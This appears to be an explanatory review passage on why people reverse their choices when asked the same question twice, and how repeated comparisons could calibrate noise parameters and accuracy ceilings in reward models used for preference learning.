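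In some questions, both bets paid either $25 or $5, but one was plainly better. Its chance of paying $25 was between 55% and 80%, and the other bet had the odds swapped. Of the students, 64% mixed on at least one of these questions. When the better bet had an 80% chance of paying $25, those who mixed picked it an average of 15.5 times out of 20. If these were independent noisy choices, the scaled gap would be about 1.2. Yet when other students faced the same question once in a later experiment, 98% picked the better bet.

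Students mixed their choices just as much when a single draw settled all twenty bets, which suggests they weren't mixing because they thought a losing bet was due to win. In an online version, the researchers told one group that it would be doing them a favor by choosing the same bet every time. This made no detectable difference, which suggests people weren't mixing because they thought the researchers wanted varied answers.

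In the later experiment, 93 students made their choices one at a time and learned after each whether it was the one that would count. Only 41% now mixed when one bet was plainly better, and the share was still only 45% when they went back to giving twenty answers at once. Mixing between a risky bet and a safe payment didn't fall detectably.

This suggests that some people mix on purpose and are wrong to do so. In the original experiment, people who mixed between a bet and a plainly worse one gave up about $1.20 in expected payment, and some people stopped mixing once they considered each choice separately. Mixing between a risky and a safe bet didn't clearly leave people worse off, and looks more like a real preference. So a deliberate reversal can be an error, but estimating β from it would be misleading whether or not it is one.

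### The case for noise

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues argue that ordinary noise, which matters more when two options are close in value, explains most reversals. Agranov and Ortoleva had reported that utility gaps explained little once they controlled for which pairs were hard. But the hard pairs were also the ones with small utility gaps, so the label and the gap measured almost the same thing. The difference in average payoff was at most 36 cents for the hard pairs and at least 75 cents for the easy ones. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues report the token amounts as dollars, but each token was worth five cents.

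The researchers' first new experiment used seven of the original pairs and 30 new ones, most with intermediate utility gaps. They estimated each person's utility curve from 20 other pairs. People reversed their choices more often when the estimated gap was smaller. When the researchers kept only the seven original pairs, including the "hard" label in the analysis cut the estimated effect of the gap by more than half, which shows how the original analysis could have missed that effect.

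The experiment also tested whether people's reversals matched the mix they wanted. After making each choice four times, people saw every pair again and picked an urn with four balls, each standing for one of the two lotteries. An urn with three balls for A and one for B gave a 75% chance of A. People could therefore ask, at no cost, for any share that four choices can produce. They asked for a mix in 945 of 3,811 cases, but the mix matched their earlier choices in only 15% of those.

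We shouldn't expect an exact match, though. Someone who wants a 75% chance of choosing A and randomizes separately each time will choose A in exactly three of four repetitions only 42% of the time. The table compares the results with what this kind of randomizing would produce.

| Among the 945 cases where people asked for a mix | Observed | Expected from mental coin flips |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier choices matched the mix exactly | 15% | 41% |
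| All four earlier choices were the same | 61% | 25% |

The mismatch is still large, but the cases where people reversed matter more for a repeat test. People changed their answer at least once in 716 cases, and in 49% of these they turned down the free mix and asked for one lottery outright. Those reversals probably weren't deliberate. The other 51% may or may not have been deliberate, since people are more willing to accept a mix when they hardly care which lottery they get.

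The second experiment measured coin flips instead of reversals. Halving all the prizes, which should bring the options closer in value, raised the share of free coin flips from 4.7% to 5.5% among 225 people. This supports the idea that people are more willing to randomize when the options are close in value, but the effect is small.

In the third experiment, 221 people saw the seven original pairs four times without a coin and four times with one. They took the coin in 11.9% of choices when it was free and 4.5% when it cost between 10p and 50p. Of the 221 people, 56 (25%) paid for a flip at least once. That is similar to Agranov and Ortoleva's 29%, which is also a share of people rather than choices, although the 221 had about twice as many chances to pay as Agranov and Ortoleva's participants.

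Closeness again predicted reversals in the third experiment, but its effect on coin flips was too small to detect. People who reversed more often also weren't noticeably more likely to flip the coin (correlation 0.07). If reversals were mainly an attempt to randomize, the same people should have tended to do both.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues accept that some people like to randomize. They call the in-a-row result "convincing evidence of a preference for randomization" when the option is explicit and salient. None of their experiments repeated pairs in a row, so they only suggest other explanations for that result, such as new noise on every choice. They also accept that a few of the reversals in their third experiment were deliberate. About 90% of the participants noticed the repeats, and 84% of those said they had tried to be consistent. Of the 31 who hadn't tried, ten mentioned hedging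 and twelve described a change of mind. If so many people were trying to repeat their choices, the measured reversal rate probably understates how noisy those choices were.

Noise that depends on the utility gap also doesn't easily explain why people in *Stable Randomization* pick the worse bet much more often when they answer twenty times than when they answer once, since the gap is the same in both cases. It can explain why they mix less as the better bet improves, as Alós-Ferrer and colleagues point out.

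Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025), in *Beyond Noise*, repeated Agranov and Ortoleva's design with 109 students in Rome and a new set of lotteries. On hard pairs, students changed their answer in 38% of cases when the repeats were far apart and in 27% when they came in a row. On easy pairs, they did so in 34% and 20% of cases. Part of the drop would have happened anyway, because each pair appeared four times when the repeats were far apart and only three times when they came in a row. Manghi and colleagues interpret the remaining changes as deliberate. Their result confirms that people still vary their answers when repeats are announced, but it doesn't separate a wish to mix from new noise on each choice any better than the original did.

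Even when nobody announces the repeats, some people may mix their answers on purpose once they recognise a question. Offering people a free mix of the two options at the end, as in the urn task, gives a rough idea of how many reversals this could explain.

### How much indifference can explain

Davidson and Marschak warned that treating every reversal as a sign of indifference "would probably make indifference all-pervasive". Indifference would then fit any set of answers, so it would not explain why a person gave particular ones.

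Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025), in *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis*, tested whether indifference could explain reversals. They gave 308 people in Britain and Germany 15 menus of two to four lotteries, five times each, without feedback. People could put off a choice for a small fee. If someone chose different lotteries from the same menu at different times, Dohmen and Gerasimou treated those lotteries as tied for best. They then checked whether the person's choices from all the menus fitted a single ranking with ties. In such a ranking, someone who is indifferent between A and B, and between B and C, must also be indifferent between A and C. If they always chose A over C, indifference can't explain their answers.

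Eighty people (26%) passed this test over all 75 decisions. The choices of 34 of them fitted a single ranking without ties, while those of the other 46 fitted one only if some lotteries were tied. Indifference can therefore account for the reversals of a sizable minority, but no stable ranking, even with ties, explains the choices of the remaining 228 people.

The test can also classify a noisy preference as indifference. Someone who prefers A and picks it 90% of the time has a 41% chance of picking B at least once in five tries, which would count as indifference. An indifferent person who picks at random has a 1 in 16 chance of choosing the same lottery all five times, which would look like a firm preference. Of the 80 people who passed, 65 also met the conditions that Dohmen and Gerasimou tested for random utility, so changing preferences could explain their answers too.

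People became more consistent with practice. The share whose choices fitted a single ranking without ties rose from 34% in the first round to 57.5% in the last. Real ties shouldn't disappear with practice, although people may settle into a habit of picking the same lottery. Some of the early inconsistency was therefore probably due to mistakes or unfamiliarity. The share who chose a plainly worse lottery also fell, from 7% to 3%. Spicer and colleagues, by contrast, found that people became more consistent without making better choices.

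A small bonus can help distinguish a tie from noise. Suppose two people each reverse half the time when choosing between two gambles, and the researcher adds $1 to every prize in one of the gambles. If the gambles were tied for the first person, who chooses precisely, with a β of 4 per dollar, that person's reversal rate drops to about 4%. The second person's choices are noisier, with a β of 0.25 per dollar, and their rate falls only to 49%.

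### Consistent but wrong

A low reversal rate doesn't show that someone is choosing well, because a person who makes the same mistake every time, as in the Linda problem, never reverses.

Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and Garagnani (2025), in *Noise and Bias*, studied a task where the correct answer is known. In one version, the left urn holds seven black balls and three white ones, and the right urn holds three black and seven white. The computer picks one of the urns with known odds and draws four balls from it, putting each one back before drawing the next. The participant sees the balls and guesses which urn they came from. Each of 166 students in Zurich made 300 such guesses and earned 0.15 Swiss francs for every correct one.

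Suppose the computer picks the left urn 70% of the time, and the draw is one black ball and three white. The balls favor the right urn strongly enough to outweigh the starting odds, so the right urn is 70% likely. Someone who takes the tempting shortcut of ignoring the balls and choosing the urn that was more likely at the start will guess left every time they see this draw. Their reversal rate will be zero, but they will lose 70% of these bets.

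The students made far more errors when the shortcut conflicted with the right answer. The fitted model implies that a typical student got about 21% of those guesses wrong, compared with about 2% when the starting odds were even and the shortcut gave no answer. The students also made more errors when the two urns were closer in expected payoff, as the logit rule predicts, so noise and bias both contributed to the errors.

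These are error rates, and the study didn't measure reversals. A reversal rate couldn't replace them, because someone who is wrong 21% of the time and someone who is wrong 79% of the time would both reverse 33% of the time if their answers were independent.

Relying more on a rule of thumb can make a person look less noisy. In the model that Alós-Ferrer and colleagues propose, people sometimes work out the answer and sometimes follow a rule of thumb, which usually gives more consistent answers. Suppose one person works out the answer and is right 80% of the time, while another follows the rule and gives the same wrong answer 95% of the time. The first person reverses on 32% of repeats and the second on less than 10%. A researcher needs some questions with known answers to find out which of them chooses better.

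## Using the estimate in a preference learner

A reward model is usually a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number. Developers fit it by adjusting the network to make the choices people made as probable as possible under the logit rule. If two responses get rewards of 2 and 0.5, the gap is 1.5, and with β set to 1 the first response has an 82% chance of being chosen. If the annotator picks the second one, training pushes the two rewards closer together.

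Setting β to 2 instead would change very little, because the network could halve every reward. For this reason, *POLAR* (2022), a paper on a robotics toolbox, notes that the right noise setting depends on both the range of the utilities and the expected noise. With β set to 1, the fitted gaps are scaled gaps. Duplicates also measure scaled gaps, so they can test the model's predictions.

### Checking the size of the reward gaps

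If a fitted model has a reward gap of d on some pair, it predicts that people will reverse their choice on that pair at a rate of 1/(1 + cosh d). Averaging this over all the duplicates gives a predicted rate to compare with the observed one. Suppose a third of the duplicates have a gap of 0.5, a third 1.5 and a third 3. The model then predicts a reversal rate of 29%. If people reverse 36% of the time, the gaps are too large, and multiplying them all by about 0.68 raises the predicted rate to match.

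| Fitted gap | Predicted reversal rate | Gap after shrinking | New predicted rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| 1.5 | 0.30 | 1.02 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 2.04 | 0.20 |
| Average | 0.29 | | 0.36 |

Developers have to find the factor by trial and error on a computer. Converting the two average rates into scaled gaps and dividing one by the other would give an inaccurate value, 0.75, because averages over pairs of different difficulty don't convert accurately. The factor is also imprecise in a small test. With 200 independent repeats, the 95% interval runs from about 0.44 to 0.96.

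The check assumes that repeats are independent and that everyone shares one set of values. A reward model trained on many people's labels learns what share of them pick each response. If 75 people in 100 firmly prefer A and the rest firmly prefer B, the model fits a gap of 1.10 and predicts reversals 38% of the time, but nobody reverses. Increasing the gaps to match the observed reversal rate would make the model predict that almost everyone prefers A, when only 75% do.

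Differences in taste and people's memory of their earlier answers both push the observed rate below the prediction, so a low rate is hard to interpret. Neither can push the rate above the prediction, so a high rate means the model is overconfident, unless people changed their minds or alternated on purpose. If tastes also differ, the gaps need to shrink by even more than the formula suggests.

It helps to compare the predicted and observed reversal rates separately for small, medium and large gaps. If the extra reversals are mostly on pairs with large gaps, random clicks may be causing them, and shrinking every gap would be the wrong correction.

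Shrinking all the gaps by the same factor lowers the model's confidence but doesn't change which response it ranks higher, so its accuracy stays the same. For the largest gap in the table, the predicted chance that a person picks the better response falls from 95% to 88%. The shrinkage also matters in RLHF, where developers usually train a language model to earn reward minus a penalty for drifting from its starting point. Multiplying the rewards by 0.68 has the same effect as making the penalty 47% larger. Developers who tune the penalty by trial and error may therefore have already corrected for overconfident rewards without knowing it.

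### Comparing annotators

Suppose two annotators see the same pairs twice, and one reverses 10% of their choices while the other reverses 32%. If the pairs are equally hard and the utility gaps are the same for both people, their scaled gaps are 2.89 and 1.39. The first annotator's β is therefore about 2.1 times the second's, whatever the unit of utility. With the mix of gaps in the table above, the ratio would be about 3.8, because nearly all of the first annotator's reversals would come from the closest pairs.

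A team could use these relative values of β in the logit rule when it fits the reward model, so that a surprising answer from the noisier annotator changes the estimated rewards less. But the values would be wrong if the first annotator cares more about factual errors and so sees a larger gap between an accurate response and an inaccurate one. If their gap is 2.1 times as large and both annotators have the same β, the reversal rates are exactly the same as before. The team would then mistake the second annotator's mild preference for a strong preference expressed carelessly.

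More sophisticated statistics can't separate differences in noise from differences in preference. Swait and Louviere (1993), in *The Role of the Scale Parameter*, pointed out that two groups with identical utilities get different logit coefficients if one group's choices are noisier. Hess and Train (2017), in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models*, examined several models that researchers had used to separate the two and showed that none of them can. The parameter researchers label as noise also picks up any tendency for people who care more about one feature to care more about the others.

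Annotators' own ratings of how strongly they prefer a response leave the same ambiguity. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) found that some annotators' stated strength of preference predicts whether another annotator will agree with them, with a correlation of 0.30 over 57,566 votes. However, the paper acknowledges that the data can't distinguish a larger reward gap from a larger gap relative to the noise.

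Money can supply the missing unit. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) proposes attaching known payments to the options and estimating each person's β from the resulting choices. Suppose someone has a scaled gap of 2.2 in favour of A, and adding $1 to B lowers it to 1.2. Their β is 1 per dollar, and A is worth $2.20 more to them than B. If the dollar lowered the gap only to 1.7, their β would be 0.5 per dollar and A would be worth $4.40 more. This works when people receive what they choose, but an annotator judging responses for strangers has little reason to give up a dollar for the better one.

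Comparing reversal rates between working conditions is safer than comparing them between people. If a team randomly assigns annotators to short or long instructions, the two groups should have similar tastes on average. A difference in their reversal rates on the same pairs is then more likely to reflect a difference in noise, although the longer instructions might also change what people look for.

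### A ceiling on accuracy

If people don't always repeat their own choices, no model can predict every fresh choice correctly. The best it can do is name the option that the person picks more often. If they pick that option with probability p, the model is right with probability p. Since their test-retest agreement, a, is 1 − r, the formula for getting p from the reversal rate becomes

p = (1 + √(2a − 1))/2

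When agreement is 68%, the square root is 0.6 and the highest possible accuracy is 80%, if all the pairs are equally hard. If the pairs differ in difficulty, the highest possible accuracy is below 80%. This is because the curve of p against a flattens as a rises, so the average p is lower than the formula gives for the average agreement.

The ceiling can be lower, but not below 68%. A model that copies each person's first answer matches the second answer 68% of the time, and a model that always names the favoured option does at least as well. The ceiling is exactly 68% if 64% of the pairs are coin flips and the other 36% are certain, because the best model then gets half of the first group right and all of the second.

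| Test-retest agreement | Lowest possible ceiling | Highest possible ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 72% |
| 68% | 68% | 80% |
| 80% | 80% | 89% |
| 90% | 90% | 95% |

These bounds apply to a model whose input identifies the person choosing. If tastes differ and the input doesn't identify the person, the model's ceiling is lower. The bounds also assume independent answers and stable preferences. If people remembered some of their first answers, both bounds are too high.

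In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people preferred the same response in 51 of 75 repeats, or 68%. True agreement could plausibly be between 54% and 82%, so the ceiling for predicting choices could be between 54% and 90%. Some of the 24 changes may also have been moves to "about the same". If 14 of them were, agreement on the other 61 repeats was 84%, and the ceiling for predicting choices like those would be between 84% and 91%.

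The paper's reward model reached 72.8% accuracy on pairs where people had called one response "much better". Agreement on repeats of such pairs was 73.9%, which puts the ceiling on accuracy between 73.9% and 85%. The researchers describe the model's accuracy as approaching the 73.9% figure, but the model may have more room to improve than that comparison suggests. If the pairs were all equally hard, a model with 72.8% accuracy would pick the response people choose more often only about 83% of the time.

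Researchers more often estimate a ceiling from disagreement between people. *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of preferences about AI-generated graphic design, has five raters for each pair. On average, 74.1% of them side with the majority, and the paper treats this as a natural upper bound for a model. That is only about five points above the 69% expected if all five raters chose at random.

### Does a better β improve learning?

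*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* tested this in 2022, mostly with simulated people. They moved through grids of coloured cells, and a learner inferred which colours they valued. The learner chose from 1,000 candidate reward functions of fixed magnitude, so unlike a neural network, it couldn't compensate for a wrong β by rescaling the rewards. When the simulated people were very noisy, a learner with β fixed at 1 did much worse than one that fitted β from calibration data, which did about as well as a learner given the true value.

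Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it, because a learner with too high a β treats every mistake as strong evidence about the person's preferences. Suppose someone picks an option worth 2 units less than the alternative. Under the true reward function, a learner with a β of 1 gives that choice a probability of 12%, while one with a β of 3 gives it 0.25% and will nearly rule out the true reward function.

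A fitted β doesn't always capture systematic bias. In simulations where people demonstrated what they wanted, fitting β helped when they were short-sighted or paid too much attention to the most intense moments, but made little difference when they were too optimistic about what would happen. The best β for the optimists changed between reward functions, so a value fitted on one didn't carry over to another. Even where fitting helped, the learner often did much worse than one that knew the exact bias.

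The paper also reports a study with seven people. Fitting β helped when they demonstrated what they wanted through a deliberately awkward interface, but it made little difference for comparisons, because people rarely chose the worse option. The gain was especially large when the learner could choose which kind of feedback to request. The study is good evidence that fitting β helps when a system combines several kinds of feedback, but weak evidence that it helps with comparisons alone.

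More recent work on comparisons suggests that estimating a separate β for each worker helps a little with ordinary workers and a lot with bad ones. In *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) estimated rewards and each worker's β together, normalizing the rewards to fix the scale. In one dataset, 4,091 workers judged which of two faces looked older. A plain Bradley-Terry model ordered 79.01% of pairs correctly, and the new method ordered 79.21% correctly. In a smaller dataset about the difficulty of reading passages, accuracy rose from 68.04% to 69.59%.

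The gain on faces was probably small partly because the dataset's creators had already removed workers who failed easy questions. When Shejole and colleagues added artificial spammers until they made up 44% of workers, the plain model's rankings became much worse, while rankings from models that estimated each worker's reliability worsened least.

Their method learns β from how well a worker's answers fit the rewards inferred from everyone's answers. This suits questions with a right answer, such as which of two people is older. With matters of taste, someone who consistently holds a minority view could get a β near zero, as though they were clicking at random, or even a negative β. Duplicate comparisons would reveal the mistake, because that person would rarely reverse their choice.

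When every comparison is equally noisy, the learner mainly needs more data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) considers a learner that compares every response in a set with every other and picks the one that wins most often. For any fixed level of noise, the expected difference in reward between that response and the best one approaches zero as the set grows.

Noise that varies between comparisons can be more harmful. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) lets β depend on how much attention a person pays to each question, and gives an example in which a standard Bradley-Terry fit puts rewards in the wrong order. Three responses are enough for this to happen. Suppose A, B and C are worth 3, 2 and 0, and β is 0.5 when people compare A with B, 0.1 for A with C, and 1 for B with C. A beats B 62% of the time and C 57% of the time, while B beats C 88% of the time. With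 equal numbers of each comparison, the Bradley-Terry model ranks responses by their total wins. B wins 63% of its comparisons and A only 60%, so the model ranks B first.

Repeating the comparisons would show that the fitted model was wrong. People would reverse their choices 49% of the time on A and C and 21% of the time on B and C, while the model predicts about 40% for both pairs.

Horter and colleagues used their AI judge to lower β for choices that probably reflected a cognitive bias. A label with a β of 0.1 initially moves the rewards only a tenth as much as one with a β of 1. They tested the method on questions designed to provoke cognitive biases, with simulated annotators who favoured the biased answer three times out of four. After training with the adjusted β, a language model gave the right answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% before training. After training with any of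 the fixed β values they tried, from 0.1 to 1, it was right only about 1.7% of the time.

The fixed values probably all failed because a single β mostly rescales the rewards, so it can't stop the model from learning what most of the labels favour. The adjusted β worked because the AI judge could usually tell which answer was biased. For types of bias where the judge was more than 85% accurate, the share of right answers was over 80 percentage points higher than with a fixed β. Where the judge was less than 55% accurate, it was at most one point higher. The experiment therefore shows the value of detecting bad labels more than the value of measuring noise. Estimating β from duplicates could even make the problem of bad labels worse, because consistently biased people would get a high β.

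### Existing uses of duplicates

No published system appears to set β from duplicates. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) describes a robot that uses a different β for each feature of each question, but these values are based on assumptions about what the person will pay attention to.

The closest use is in *RobotEQ 3.0*, where Zhang, Che and colleagues (2026) asked ten people which actions they would want a robot to take in 1,800 situations. Each person unknowingly answered 20 of the questions twice. Zhang and colleagues gave more weight to more consistent people when averaging scores for how well AI models predicted each person's choices. They didn't use these weights to train a reward model or estimate a β.

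*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) uses duplicates to monitor annotators. In its model, an annotator either commits to a label or picks one at random. If committed annotators never changed their answers, a reversal rate of 20% would mean that 40% of the labels were random. Ghafouri and colleagues propose giving less weight to unreliable responses when training reward models, with consistency over time as one test of reliability, but they haven't built such a system.

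Survey researchers already use repeated questions to correct their results. *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments* (Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues, 2026) replicated eight published studies in which people choose between two profiles, such as political candidates. When asked the same question again moments later, people picked the same profile only about 75% of the time. If every answer has the same chance of being the opposite of what the person prefers, that chance is about 15%. Such errors shrink differences between groups of answers to 71% of their true size, so a measured effect of 10 percentage points corresponds to a true effect of about 14.

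This correction works on averages over many people, so one repeated question per person is enough, according to the page for the accompanying software, *Correct Measurement-Error Bias*. Setting a separate β for each annotator would take far more repeats. With 20 duplicates and a true reversal rate of 25%, estimating the rate one standard error too low gives a scaled gap of 2.4, and estimating it one standard error too high gives 1.2. Two equally careful annotators could easily seem to differ by a factor of two. A team setting individual βs would need to pull each person's estimate towards the group average, or else estimate one β for each set of working conditions.
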